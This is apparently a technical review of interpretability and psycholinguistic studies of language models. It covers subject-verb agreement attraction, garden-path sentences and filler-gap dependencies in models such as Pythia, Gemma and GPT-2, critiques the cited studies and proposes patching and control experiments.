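Average accuracy cannot distinguish the first two phases, because always choosing *is* and always following the nearest noun both score 50 percent on sentences with a second noun.

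Michaelov and Arnett call their analysis exploratory. They suggest that the models may learn the frequencies of single words first, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. If the early reliance on the nearest noun remains in the trained model as a separate mechanism, it could contribute to attraction, and a search for the mechanism that carries the subject's number to the verb would miss it.

### What a single channel predicts

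Suppose that a model had only one channel, which carried the subject's number to the verb. The log-odds would be aS, and the agreement gap would be a in every condition. The table shows how the gap would change with one added component, followed by the gaps in bits that the regressions of von der Malsburg and Padó imply:

| | Singular subject, singular noun | Singular subject, plural noun | Plural subject, plural noun | Plural subject, singular noun |
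|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel only | a | a | a | a |
| With a bias towards singular verbs | a + c | a + c | a − c | a − c |
| With a signal from the attractor | a + b | a − b | a + b | a − b |
| With a signal from plural attractors that counts only after singular subjects | a | a − d | a | a |
| Measured, prepositional phrases | 7.2 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Measured, relative clauses | 3.7 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 7.6 |

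The channel alone fails in both constructions. Adding a frequency bias doesn't help, because the bias leaves the gap the same for both attractors. An ordinary attractor signal would lower the gap when the nouns mismatch, but by the same amount after singular and plural subjects. With prepositional phrases, however, the gap falls by more than 2 bits after a singular subject and by only 0.3 bits after a plural one.

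The fourth row, combined with a frequency bias, comes much closer, reproducing the measured gaps to within 0.4 bits. The fitted values are a = 6.4, c = 0.8 and d = 2.3 for prepositional phrases, and a = 5.5, c = −1.8 and d = 1.0 for relative clauses. Fitting four numbers with three parameters is a weak test, but the values make sense. The subject's effect (a) is similar in the two constructions, and the bias (c) changes sign as expected, because the first experiment used *was* and *were* while the second used verbs whose plural form is usually more common.

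A model could treat plural attractors differently from singular ones in at least two ways. A later neuron might saturate, so that a plural attractor adds nothing once the subject has supplied a full plural signal. Or plural nouns might draw more attention than singular ones, so that a plural attractor takes attention weight from a singular subject but a singular attractor takes little from a plural subject. The plural detectors in Pythia-1b's circuit, which barely activate on singular nouns, are compatible with either mechanism.

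A rule that favours plural verbs right after plural nouns is less plausible as the main source of the attraction, because the attraction was still 2.4 bits in the prepositional sentences, where an adverb came between the attractor and the verb.

One result in the relative clauses has nothing to do with number. After plural subjects, changing *marines* to *marine* lowered the surprisal of the correct verb form by 0.8 bits and that of the wrong form by 0.5 bits. A number signal can only make one form more probable at the expense of the other. Since both became more probable, the change must have raised the total probability of the verb across its two forms.

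The agreement gap removes most of that shared change, and the results for relative clauses then look less erratic. Averaged over the models, attraction reduces the gap by 1 bit after singular subjects and has no effect after plural ones, the same asymmetry found in humans. The criticism of transformers as models of reading time still stands, because reading times are supposed to follow surprisal, not the gap. The average may also hide real differences between models.

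Relative clauses also make the attractor, rather than the subject, the distant noun. In *The marines who the officer*, the model predicts the verb at *officer*, so the subject's number is already available there. Marks and colleagues found that the circuit for agreement within a relative clause resembles the one for adjacent subjects and verbs. Any influence from *marines* has to come through an attention head. If this head normally carries the number of a distant subject, ablating it should remove the attraction here and leave agreement mostly intact. With a prepositional phrase, the same ablation should badly damage agreement.

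### The experiment that would decide

The attractor swap suggested for Pythia-1b's head can show whether the attractor's signal travels inside the channel or by another route, provided that the researcher patches the channel separately in each condition:

1. Measure the gap in all four conditions, keeping the items that the model gets wrong.
2. Run *The guard near the doctors* with the channel's output from *The guard near the doctor*.
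3. Do the same for *The guards near the doctor*, with the output from *The guards near the doctors*.
4. Repeat both swaps with the head's attention weights alone, then with only the information that it copies.
5. Swap the subject's number as well, and report the result separately for matching and mismatching attractors.
6. Repeat everything with a control head, and with relative clauses.

If a model had the average gaps for prepositional phrases, the attractor swaps would give these results:

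| Source of the attraction | Guard near the doctors | Guards near the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Entirely inside the channel | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Entirely on another route | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Almost all the evidence would come from singular subjects, because plural subjects produce so little attraction to remove. Pooling the two would halve the measured effect.

If patching the attention weights is enough to return the gap to 7.2, the head attended to the wrong noun, which is the transformer equivalent of a retrieval error. If patching the copied information is enough, that information was already mixed when the head copied it, which is closer to an encoding error. If neither swap changes the gap, the researcher should repeat them with other heads and with the neurons at the last word. Testing early checkpoints too would show whether any route found through them is left over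 from the nearest-noun phase.

In the sentences used in the human experiments, the prepositional version has an adverb before the verb, and Pythia-1b's known circuit loses half of its sufficiency when an adverb is there. A researcher would need to find the channel again at the adverb or remove the adverb from the items.

No published study appears to have run this experiment. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* has suitable sentences but does not include the attractor swap. The paired prompts in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* differ in the subject pronoun, so they cannot isolate an attractor's effect. Finlayson and colleagues suggested in 2021 examining the examples a model gets wrong.

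*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) is the nearest precedent. It intervened on sentences with attractors by changing whether BERT's internal representation marked a word as inside a relative clause. In the middle layers, this altered the rate of agreement errors, partly as predicted. Pushing the representation towards "outside the clause", which is correct for the verb, reduced errors by at most 2 percentage points, probably because BERT already marked the verb correctly in most sentences. The intervention shows that information about clauses affects attraction in BERT, but it did not target the number signal, so how the attractor's number reaches the verb is still unknown.

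## Garden-path sentences as a test of how models represent ambiguity

In a garden-path sentence, two analyses remain possible for several words. After *When the girl attacked the lamb*, the lamb may be what the girl attacked or the subject of a new clause. A researcher can examine a model's activations at *lamb* to see whether the model represents one analysis or both, and examine them again after a later word has ruled one out.

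### Three constructions and their controls

Recent studies mostly use three constructions. Each label gives the misleading analysis before the slash and the correct one after it. A complement is a phrase that completes a verb's meaning, such as its object, and "zero complement" means the verb has none.

| Construction | Garden-path sentence | Misleading reading | Correct reading | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
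| NP/Z (noun phrase or zero complement) | When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | She attacked the lamb | She attacked, and the lamb stayed calm | Comma after *attacked* |
| NP/S (noun phrase or sentence) | The girl found the lamb remained calm | She found the lamb | She found that the lamb stayed calm | *that* after *found* |
| MV/RR (main verb or reduced relative clause) | The girl fed the lamb remained calm | She gave food to the lamb | The girl who was given lamb stayed calm | *who was* before *fed* |

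These examples come from the SAP (syntactic ambiguity processing) Benchmark, which Huang and colleagues published in 2024. It has 24 items for each construction. *Remained* is the disambiguating word in all three sentences, so differences between the constructions cannot come from that word. People slow down most in MV/RR sentences, less in NP/Z and least in NP/S.

Hanna and Mueller changed the verb to avoid adding words, as in their NP/Z item with *signed*, *rejected* and *arrived*. For NP/S, *The guitarist knew the song* is ambiguous, while replacing *knew* with *wrote* makes *the song* an object, and replacing it with *said* makes *the song* the subject of a new clause. Some of these controls are odd English, such as *After the politician arrived the bill*, which would normally have a comma after *arrived*. In Pythia-70m, such sentences only reduced the preference for the misleading reading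 to about zero, when they should have reversed it.

### One reading or several, repair or reanalysis

Psycholinguists have argued for decades about whether readers of such sentences build one analysis at a time (serial accounts) or keep several and rank them (parallel accounts). A separate dispute is whether, at *remained*, readers repair the analysis they already have or reanalyse the sentence by building a new structure from its words.

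Each account becomes a claim about a model's features once the researcher has found some that mark *bill* as an object and others that mark it as a subject:

| Account | Claim about *After the politician signed the bill was* | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | At *bill*, only the features for one reading are active | Features for both readings are active in the same sentence |
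| Parallel | At *bill*, features for both readings are active because both readings are possible | Both are just as active when only one reading is possible |
| Repair | From *was* onwards, the model uses the earlier subject and object features, keeping some and discarding others | Ablating those features changes nothing after *was* |
| Reanalysis | From *was* onwards, the model uses only earlier features that favour neither reading, such as word detectors, and may compute new subject and object features | Ablating the earlier subject and object features changes the output after *was* |

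The table follows Hanna and Mueller's definitions, but they count a model as parallel whenever features for both readings are active, while the table also requires a comparison with unambiguous sentences.

In a left-to-right transformer, the vectors at *bill* don't change when the model processes *was*. Any repair to the parse therefore has to happen at later positions, where attention heads can use some of the old features and ignore others.

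### Finding the features and clamping them

Hanna and Mueller studied Pythia-70m, which has only six layers, and the larger Gemma-2-2b, using sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained. They proceeded as follows:

1. They adapted 72 sentences, 24 for each construction, and cut them off before the disambiguating word.
2. They measured the probability of a comma or full stop, which fits the misleading reading, minus the probability of *was*, which fits the correct one. Both models leaned towards the misleading reading for NP/Z and the correct one for NP/S. In MV/RR sentences Pythia gave neither continuation much probability, so Hanna and Mueller left that construction out of the main feature analyses.
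3. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much setting each feature to zero would change this difference, and kept the features with the largest effects. In Pythia, this gave 65 features for NP/Z and 155 for NP/S.
4. They labelled these features by hand, reading the texts that activated each one most strongly.
5. They clamped groups of features, fixing their activations at chosen values, to check that the labels predicted the effect on the output.

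Most features in the early layers detect a single word, such as *the*. In the later layers, some respond to subjects and others to objects. One feature in layer 4 is active wherever a subordinate clause could end, and the two readings of an NP/Z sentence differ in where that clause ends. Other features affect the output but have no clear interpretation.

To push Pythia towards the correct reading of NP/Z sentences, Hanna and Mueller set the subject features at the last noun to 2.0 and the object features to zero. They also set the clause-end features to 2.0 at the verb and to zero at the noun. This switched the model's preference from the comma to *was*. Similar changes in the opposite direction made it prefer the misleading reading of NP/S sentences. Clamping the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect.

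Random features are an even weaker control than random neurons, because nearly all of an autoencoder's 32,768 features are inactive on a given sentence. Clamping active features that mark something else, such as tense, would be a stricter test. The clamped value of 2.0 is about five to seven times the reading-specific features' average activation in the ambiguous sentences, so the result is weaker evidence about these features' usual influence.

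In Gemma, clamping reversed the model's preference on NP/S sentences, making the full stop more likely than *was*, but it also considerably disrupted the model's predictions. The probability of the full stop rose from 0.0005 to 0.4 percent, while that of *was* fell to nearly zero. Over 99 percent of the probability therefore went to other words, which may fit neither reading.

Hanna and Mueller also report the same reversals in Pythia on a larger set of 7,952 NP/Z and 7,948 NP/S sentences from the SAP Benchmark. The benchmark has only 24 items per construction, so it cannot contain that many different sentences. The data probably list each sentence once for every person who read it, or about 331 times. The original 72 sentences came from the same benchmark, so the larger set hardly tests Pythia on new material.

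### What an incomplete circuit can support

The circuits were far from complete. Faithfulness should be 1, but in Pythia it was 0.20 for NP/S and 3.48 for NP/Z, and in Gemma it was 0.07 and 0.23, respectively. Pythia's NP/Z circuit probably overshoots because it omits many features that favour the garden-path reading.

Part of the overshoot could come from how Hanna and Mueller average. They divide the circuit's preference by the full model's for each sentence and then take the mean, so a sentence on which the full model has almost no preference can dominate the result. Suppose the full model's preference is 2 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 1 and 0.6. The two ratios are 0.5 and 6, with a mean of 3.25, but dividing the circuit's total by the model's total gives only 0.76. Scores for individual sentences would show whether this happened.

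Hanna and Mueller say they cannot claim to have annotated the full mechanism, because getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. They argue that the most influential features are still enough to answer their questions.

That seems right for claims that something exists. The clamping results show that Pythia has features related to subjects, objects and clause boundaries that can change which continuation it prefers, however many other features also contribute. Claims that something is absent, such as the conclusion that models do not repair their first analysis, need a more complete circuit, because the mechanism could be in the part that was not found.

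### Two readings or two likely next words?

Hanna and Mueller tested for parallel parsing by measuring feature activations in Pythia's last three layers on the ambiguous sentences. Features for each reading had average activations between 0.27 and 0.41. Since more than half of the features in each group were active, some sentences must have activated features for both readings. This is evidence against a strictly serial account, on which the model activates features for only one reading.

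The activity of both sets of features is weaker evidence for parallel parsing. A comma and *was* are both likely next words here, so something in the model must promote each of them. Hanna and Mueller selected features because they change the relative probability of these two continuations. A feature they labelled "object noun" may represent a grammatical role, or it may only indicate that a clause is likely to end soon. In the second case, finding both sets active shows only that the model gives probability to both continuations, which was already clear from its output.

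Hanna and Mueller also trained probes to predict the grammatical relation between the verb and the last noun. The probes gave moderate probability both to *bill* being the object of *signed* and to the two words having no relation. But they also gave some probability to both answers in most of the unambiguous controls, where only one was possible. The probes are also not fully independent evidence, because in layers 3 and 4, between 35 and 45 percent of the circuit's features were among the most important features for the probe.

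The feature test used only ambiguous sentences, so the first step is to repeat it on the unambiguous versions. A further control is needed to separate the two explanations, with one possible reading but the same uncertainty about the next word:

| Beginning | Possible roles of *bill* | Likely next words | If features represent readings | If features forecast words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the politician signed the bill | Object or subject | Comma or *was* | Both sets active | Both sets active |
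| After the politician rejected the bill | Object | Comma | Object features active | Object features active |
| Yesterday the bill | Subject | *was* or comma | Subject features active | Both sets active |

*Yesterday the bill* is the critical control. *The bill* is a subject, but a comma can still follow, as in *Yesterday the bill, which had stalled for months, was signed*. The researcher would choose similar beginnings after which the model divides its probability between the comma and *was* about as it does in the ambiguous sentences. If the object features are as active here as in the ambiguous sentences, their activity is not evidence that the model represents a second parse.

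Longer sentences allow a more demanding test. In *After the politician signed the bill that Congress passed*, both readings predict much the same words after *that* and diverge again only after *passed*. If clamping the subject features at *bill* still changes the model's preference between a comma and *was* after *passed*, the model has kept information about the reading even while that information did little to help predict the next word. Until someone runs such controls, the active features show that the model has not settled on one continuation, but we don't know whether it keeps two parses.

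How researchers extract features can also affect which parse they find. *Priors in Time* (2025) grouped words with similar sparse autoencoder features in sentences such as *The old man the boat*, where *man* is a verb. The groups suggested the misleading parse, in which *the old man* is a phrase. The paper's own method splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier words and a part that is new, and grouping words by the predictable part suggested the correct parse. But a left-to-right model has not yet processed *the boat* when it reaches *man*, so features that match the misleading parse at that word may accurately reflect what the model had computed so far. The paper did not test the competing parses by intervening on either kind of feature.

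### The gap between surprisal and reading time

Researchers have also used human reading times to argue about why garden-path sentences are difficult. If surprisal explains all of the difficulty, there is no need to assume a separate process of repair or reanalysis.

Surprisal predicts that people will slow down, but by far too little. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) describes the main result of Huang and colleagues, who collected self-paced reading times from 2,000 people. In MV/RR sentences, the disambiguating word and the next two words took over 300 milliseconds longer to read than in the control sentences, but GPT-2's surprisal was only about 4 bits higher. In ordinary sentences, each bit added about 2 milliseconds, so GPT-2's surprisal predicts a slowdown of about 8 milliseconds.

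At that rate, a slowdown of 300 milliseconds would require an extra 150 bits. If those bits were spread evenly over three words, each word would be about a million billion times less probable than in the control. No plausible difference in vocabulary or training text would account for a gap that large.

### Testing whether models keep too many parses

One possible explanation is that models keep more parses in play than people do. A model that still gives the correct reading some probability will be less surprised when it turns out to be true. Suppose that the misleading reading has a probability of 0.95 and the correct one 0.05, and that the probability of *was* is 0.001 under the misleading reading and 0.1 under the correct one. The overall probability of *was* is

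0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00595,

which is a surprisal of 7.4 bits. In an unambiguous control with only the correct reading, the surprisal is 3.3 bits, so the garden-path effect is 4.1 bits. A reader who had dropped the correct reading altogether would have a surprisal of 10 bits at *was* and a garden-path effect of 6.6 bits.

Timkey and colleagues could not set the number of parses in an ordinary language model, so they used recurrent neural network grammars, which build an explicit parse word by word and use it to predict each next word. A search procedure keeps only the most probable parses after each word, and they varied the maximum number kept in twelve steps from 1 to 1,000. They trained 20 networks, five for each combination of two text collections and two parsing strategies. They used ordinary sentences in the same experiment to estimate how surprisal relates to reading time.

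They also added two extreme conditions. In one, they removed every parse that fitted the correct reading, forcing the network down the garden path. In the other, they made sure at least one correct parse was always available.

Limiting the number of parses the networks kept increased the garden-path effect, which was generally largest with between 2 and 10 parses. It was smallest with a single parse, because the networks then parsed the control sentences badly too, and the disambiguating word was surprising in both versions. But even the largest effects were far below the human ones for all three constructions, as were the effects when the networks were restricted to the misleading reading. The networks also predicted reading times for ordinary sentences better when they kept more parses, so a fixed limit that made garden-path effects larger would make those predictions worse.

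This is strong evidence against the explanation for these networks. Removing the correct reading produces roughly the largest effect that any limit on parses could, and that effect was still too small. The remaining problem is that the networks assign the disambiguating word too high a probability under a reading that makes it ungrammatical. We cannot determine from this experiment how many parses GPT-2 keeps, because its parses are not explicit, but the result suggests that a different number would not close the gap.

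Timkey and colleagues think an additional process such as reanalysis is probably necessary. They cite a 2025 eye-tracking study in which surprisal accounted for the garden-path effect on trials where readers did not look back at earlier words, but greatly underpredicted how often readers looked back. Average reading times may therefore combine trials where an unexpected word slowed readers by an ordinary amount with trials where rereading slowed them much more.

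### Measuring the change of parse directly

Another possibility is that surprisal mixes the relevant quantity with an irrelevant one. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, use a formula that splits surprisal in two:

surprisal = change in beliefs about the parse + average surprisal of the word under the updated beliefs.

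The first part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the example above, seeing *was* raises the probability of the correct reading from 5 to 84 percent. This change in beliefs accounts for 3.0 of the 7.4 bits of surprisal, and the other 4.4 bits would remain even for a reader who already held the updated beliefs. Two words can cause the same change of parse and still differ greatly in surprisal because one is rarer or less plausible.

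Zhou and colleagues trained a parser to assign probabilities to parses of the whole sentence while the later words were still hidden. This imitates self-paced reading, where dashes show people how many words are left. They measured how much each new word changed these probabilities, using a family of divergences that can give extra weight to the most probable parses.

Of the measures they compared, only this one reproduced the human order of difficulty, with NP/S easiest and MV/RR hardest. Ordinary surprisal wrongly predicted that MV/RR and NP/S would be equally difficult. Giving more weight to the most probable parses improved the predictions, but the measure still underestimated the slowdown. It was also no better than the other measures at predicting which sentences within a construction were hardest. Sentences of the same construction undergo almost the same change of structure, so a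 measure that ignores the words can barely distinguish them. The human differences between items were also noisy, which limits how well any measure could predict them.

### A language model that does fit

Arguments for an additional mechanism usually start from the observation that existing language models' surprisal does not fit human reading times, but some other model's might. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) builds such a model by fine-tuning three sizes of GPT-2 on human reading times for garden-path sentences.

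For each batch of sentences, the researchers estimated how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, using only words outside the critical region. They then adjusted the model to reduce the error in its predicted reading times for all the words. In early trials, the model reduced this error by lowering the surprisal of ordinary words, which raised the estimated milliseconds per bit and so inflated the predicted slowdown. The researchers added a penalty to prevent this.

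They held out one item from each construction at a time and removed training items that shared its ambiguous verb or critical words. Here is the share of the human slowdown that GPT-2 small captured on the held-out items, measured at the word after the disambiguating one:

| Construction | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MV/RR | 7% | 73% |
| NP/S | 19% | 83% |
| NP/Z | 15% | 73% |

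The fine-tuned models also put the constructions in the right order and predicted reading times for ordinary texts better than they had before fine-tuning. Training on one construction carried over to the others. For example, after training on MV/RR alone, the predicted slowdown for NP/S rose from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds.

To test whether this method could make a model fit anything, Yoshida and colleagues tried it on relative clauses. People read *attacked* more slowly in *The reporter that the senator attacked* than in *The reporter that attacked the senator*, probably because they have to remember *the reporter* for longer. Fine-tuning captured at most 22 percent of this effect and usually worsened predictions for ordinary texts. The method therefore has limits, although more training data might reduce them.

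The garden-path result undermines the argument that surprisal theory is missing a mechanism because current models fit reading times poorly, but it does not rule out such a mechanism in people. If people reanalyse garden-path sentences and this takes time, a model trained on their reading times could learn to assign a very low probability wherever reanalysis happens. Its surprisal values would then reflect the time spent on reanalysis.

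The fine-tuned model's probabilities may not match human expectations. Fine-tuning raised GPT-2 small's perplexity on one set of stories from 53 to 80. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so the model became clearly worse at predicting text while becoming better at predicting reading times. Sentence-completion tasks cannot show whether people's expectations match the new probabilities, because they cannot measure very low probabilities. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that surprisal theory may be impossible to refute unless its supporters restrict which probabilities count as human expectations, for example by allowing only models trained on a human-sized amount of text.

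This result is a reason not to use reading times as evidence about mechanism when testing a circuit, because the same architecture can fit them well or badly depending on its training. Yoshida and colleagues did not examine what fine-tuning had changed inside the model. Clamping the subject and object features before and after fine-tuning would be a good start, since it could show whether the model now handles the ambiguity differently or only gives the disambiguating word a lower probability at the end of the same computation.

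### Questions about the finished sentence

To distinguish repair from reanalysis, Hanna and Mueller asked the models questions such as *Did the boy feed the chicken?* after *The boy fed the chicken smiled*. The correct answer is no, because someone else fed the boy. Pythia scored exactly 50 percent, often giving the same answer to every question, so Hanna and Mueller continued with Gemma, which scored 83.3 percent on NP/S and 70.9 percent on NP/Z.

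Hanna and Mueller then searched for the features that influenced Gemma's answers. These features had no overlap with the earlier NP/S circuit and 0.2 percent overlap with the NP/Z circuit. Many of the most influential features responded to phrases such as *Of course* and simply promoted *Yes*. Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma neither reuses its earlier analysis nor builds a new one when it answers.

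The lack of overlap is weak evidence for this, because Gemma's circuits had faithfulness scores of only 0.07 and 0.23. The circuits left out many features, which could include some that both tasks use. Ablation tests the claim more directly, and removing the ten strongest features on either side usually changed accuracy very little.

In the one exception, removing MV/RR features that favour the correct reading lowered accuracy on NP/Z questions from 70.9 to 60.4 percent, and removing those that favour the misleading reading raised it to 79.2 percent. Both changes are in the direction expected under repair, but with two questions for each of 24 sentences, they amount to only five and four answers.

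The questions themselves may not measure the parse very well. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, put the same questions to people and language models, and compared garden-path sentences with reordered versions that have no ambiguity. After *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods*, or *The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted*, they asked whether the man hunted the deer. Each person saw one sentence and answered one question. Here are the percentages of correct answers, with "no" always counted as correct:

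| Type of sentence | People, garden path | People, reordered | Gemma-2-9B, garden path | Gemma-2-9B, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible object (*hunted the deer*) | 13.3 | 19.8 | 14.9 | 22.4 |
| Implausible object (*hunted the child*) | 48.0 | 56.0 | 36.4 | 55.0 |
| Verb complete without an object (*washed the dog*) | 30.4 | 63.7 | 20.3 | 46.2 |

About 80 percent of people gave the "wrong" answer even when the sentence had no garden path. They were probably making a reasonable guess, since a man hunting near a deer may well be hunting it, and Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the strictly accurate answer is "not necessarily". The effect of the garden path is the difference in error rate between the garden-path and reordered versions. For people, this was only 6.5 points with plausible objects, which was not quite significant, but 33 points with verbs like *washed*, where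 *the boy washed* on its own means he washed himself. Such verbs are therefore much better for testing whether a misreading persists. Hanna and Mueller report accuracy on garden-path sentences without a reordered baseline, so some of Gemma's errors may also be guesses about what is likely.

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), a follow-up with 31 models, found that garden paths were unusually hard for strong models. At its low-effort setting, GPT-5 averaged 46.8 percent on four garden-path constructions and 93.7 percent on three other difficult ones, such as clauses nested inside clauses. People averaged 25.8 and 32.4 percent. At high effort, which lets the model write out more reasoning before it answers, GPT-5 scored 29 to 55 points higher on the garden-path constructions. Written reasoning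 gives a transformer new positions at which to restate the sentence, so it may be the nearest equivalent to rereading. But small models often did worse when they reasoned first.

*Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models* (Baitalik and Datta, 2026) also studies recovery, by following surprisal beyond the disambiguating word in 100 pairs of garden-path and control sentences. GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium showed a large jump at the disambiguating word in NP/Z sentences and smaller jumps in the other constructions. Models like BERT showed a smaller jump on average in NP/Z sentences, but they have access to the rest of the sentence, so this does not mean that they recover better.

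Baitalik and Datta measured recovery by adding up the extra surprisal over several words, starting with the disambiguating word. In the two GPT-2 models, the total averaged about 4.8, of which 3.1 came from the disambiguating word, so it mostly reflects the initial disruption. They also compared activations in the garden-path and control sentences. Apart from the embeddings, the difference peaked around layer 5 in GPT-2 and layer 17 in GPT-2-medium. Part of this difference may come from the words or punctuation that make the control unambiguous. They did not intervene on the activations, so the peaks don't show whether those layers help the model recover.

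A better test of repair would combine these measurements with Hanna and Mueller's features. The researcher would ablate the object features at *bill* in *After the politician signed the bill was vetoed* and measure the change in the surprisal of *vetoed*, then repeat this with a comma after *signed* as a control. If the model still uses the misleading analysis after *was*, the ablation should change the surprisal more in the version without the comma. Otherwise, the change should be no larger than in the control.

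## Testing whether one mechanism serves several constructions or languages

In *I know what the chef cooked*, the word *what* is the object of *cooked*, although it comes before the subject. Linguists call *what* the filler, the empty place after *cooked* the gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. The same kind of dependency appears in *It was the soup that the chef cooked* and *The soup, the chef cooked*, where the filler is *the soup*.

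A language model could handle all these sentences with one mechanism that tracks the filler and predicts a gap, or it could have learned a separate rule for each, such as making a full stop more likely when a verb follows *know what*. Either would predict the right next word in familiar types of sentence. To tell them apart, a researcher can fit an intervention on some constructions and test it on one that was left out. If it still works, the model probably represents the relation between filler and gap in a similar way across those constructions. The researcher also needs control sentences with similar words and spacing but without the relation, where the intervention should have little effect.

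### Seven constructions in Pythia

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, ran this test on Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The last column shows how often each construction occurs in a corpus of 16,622 web sentences:

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Next words | Count |
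|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question after *know* | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | full stop / him | 308 (with next row) |
| Question after *wonder* | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked | full stop / him | |
| Direct question | Who did the man like | Did the man like | question mark / him | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | was / him | 504 |
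| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | full stop / the boy | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | was / it | 6 |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked | full stop / the boy | 6 |

They used distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, and which here swaps a single learned direction between two sentences. With the cleft left out, the test works as follows:

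1. Using pairs from the other six constructions, learn a direction at one layer and one position. Swapping it should make the model continue a sentence without a filler as if it had one.
2. Freeze the direction.
3. Run *It was clear that the man liked*, but take the component along this direction from *It was the boy that the man liked*.
4. Measure how far the log-odds shift from *the boy* towards a full stop.

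At each position, they kept the largest shift across layers. Their regression for the 1.4-billion-parameter model implies these averages:

| Position | Training constructions, same animacy | Left-out construction, same animacy | Training constructions, other animacy | Left-out construction, other animacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| *the* | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Noun | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
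| Verb | 11.6 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 6.8 |

"Same animacy" means that the fillers in the training and test sentences were both people or both things.

At the verb, the effect on the left-out construction is 94 percent as large as the effect on the training constructions. But the model is about to predict the next word there, so the direction may do little more than make a full stop likely and *him* unlikely. Earlier positions better show whether the constructions share a representation of the filler. The effect on the left-out construction is only 49 to 65 percent as large at those positions, so the constructions do seem to share a representation, but only partly.

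At the verb, changing the animacy of the filler mattered more than changing the construction. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the "lexical boost" in people, who are more influenced by a sentence structure they have just encountered when the words are also the same. The words used as alternatives to a gap could also explain the result. Many of the sentences about people have *him*, while those about things have *it*, and a direction that had learned to suppress *him* would work less well against *it*. Using several possible next words in each condition would help separate the two explanations.

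Directions learned on these sentences transferred poorly to longer ones like *I know who the nurse said that the man liked*. They worked on the first few words, where nothing yet distinguishes the two types of sentence, lost much of their effect around *said that the*, and regained it by *liked*. If the model had kept the filler in the same format until the gap, the directions should have worked throughout.

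### Frequent and rare constructions

Boguraev and colleagues also trained directions on one construction at a time. These directions tended to transfer better to rare constructions than to frequent ones, and those trained on frequent constructions transferred slightly better overall. They suggest that rare constructions appear too seldom in training for a model to develop a separate mechanism, so it reuses one from a similar but more common construction.

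The main exceptions are relative clauses, the most common construction, which passed little on to the others, and topicalisation, tied for the rarest, which received little from them. Boguraev and colleagues point out that both differ grammatically from most of the other constructions. This is a plausible explanation, but with only seven constructions it would be easy to find a similar one for almost any exception.

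The measure could also create some of the asymmetry. Suppose we replaced the model's entire final activation, rather than one direction. It would then make the same prediction as for the sentence with the filler, so the shift in log-odds would be

D = log [P(him | that) / P(full stop | that)] − log [P(him | who) / P(full stop | who)].

Here "that" and "who" stand for the sentences without and with a filler, and D measures how strongly the model distinguishes them. If D is 12 for pseudo-clefts and 4 for topicalisation, a direction that transfers half of the difference produces shifts of 6 and 2. Transfer would then appear greater for pseudo-clefts only because the model handles them better. Boguraev and colleagues divided the shifts by those on the training construction, which does not correct for this. Dividing each shift by D for the tested construction would correct for it.

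Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated part of the experiment on a model trained on much less text. It has the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 and learned from about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child encounters by age 12. They tested direct questions and topicalisation at 19 checkpoints, repeating each search at least six times. These are the shifts at 100 million tokens:

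| Direction learned on | Tested on direct questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Desai and Nair predicted more transfer from the common construction (questions) to the rare one (topicalisation), but found the opposite. The asymmetry remains when each transfer effect is divided by the effect within the tested construction, which gives 74 percent for transfer to questions and 63 percent for transfer to topicalisation. But all the checkpoints come from one training run, and the regression treated 4,560 measurements as independent. The asymmetry also disappeared with further training, so it provides little evidence about frequency in general.

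The average shift was about 0.8 after 1 million tokens and 3 after 10 million, and exceeded 8 only after about 50 million. Children are sensitive to these dependencies at around 18 months, so Desai and Nair argue that human learners need biases specific to language. The argument is hard to assess because the model's log-odds and children's responses have no common scale. The four main experiments also lack control sentences without the dependency. Desai and Nair acknowledge that punctuation may have affected the results, and a direction that promoted both full stops and question marks could transfer between these constructions.

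### Four rival explanations for transfer

An intervention can transfer for several reasons besides a shared mechanism:

| Rival explanation | Why the intervention would transfer | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | Training and test sentences contain the same verbs, fillers or next words | Use new vocabulary and several possible next words |
| Shared positions | The filler and the verb are always about the same distance apart | Vary the distance, and test another relation at the same distance |
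| A signal that the sentence may end | Anything that promotes a full stop works in most constructions | Test verbs that need no object, without any filler |
| An overly powerful intervention | The training creates the effect | Train with swapped labels, and on an untrained model |

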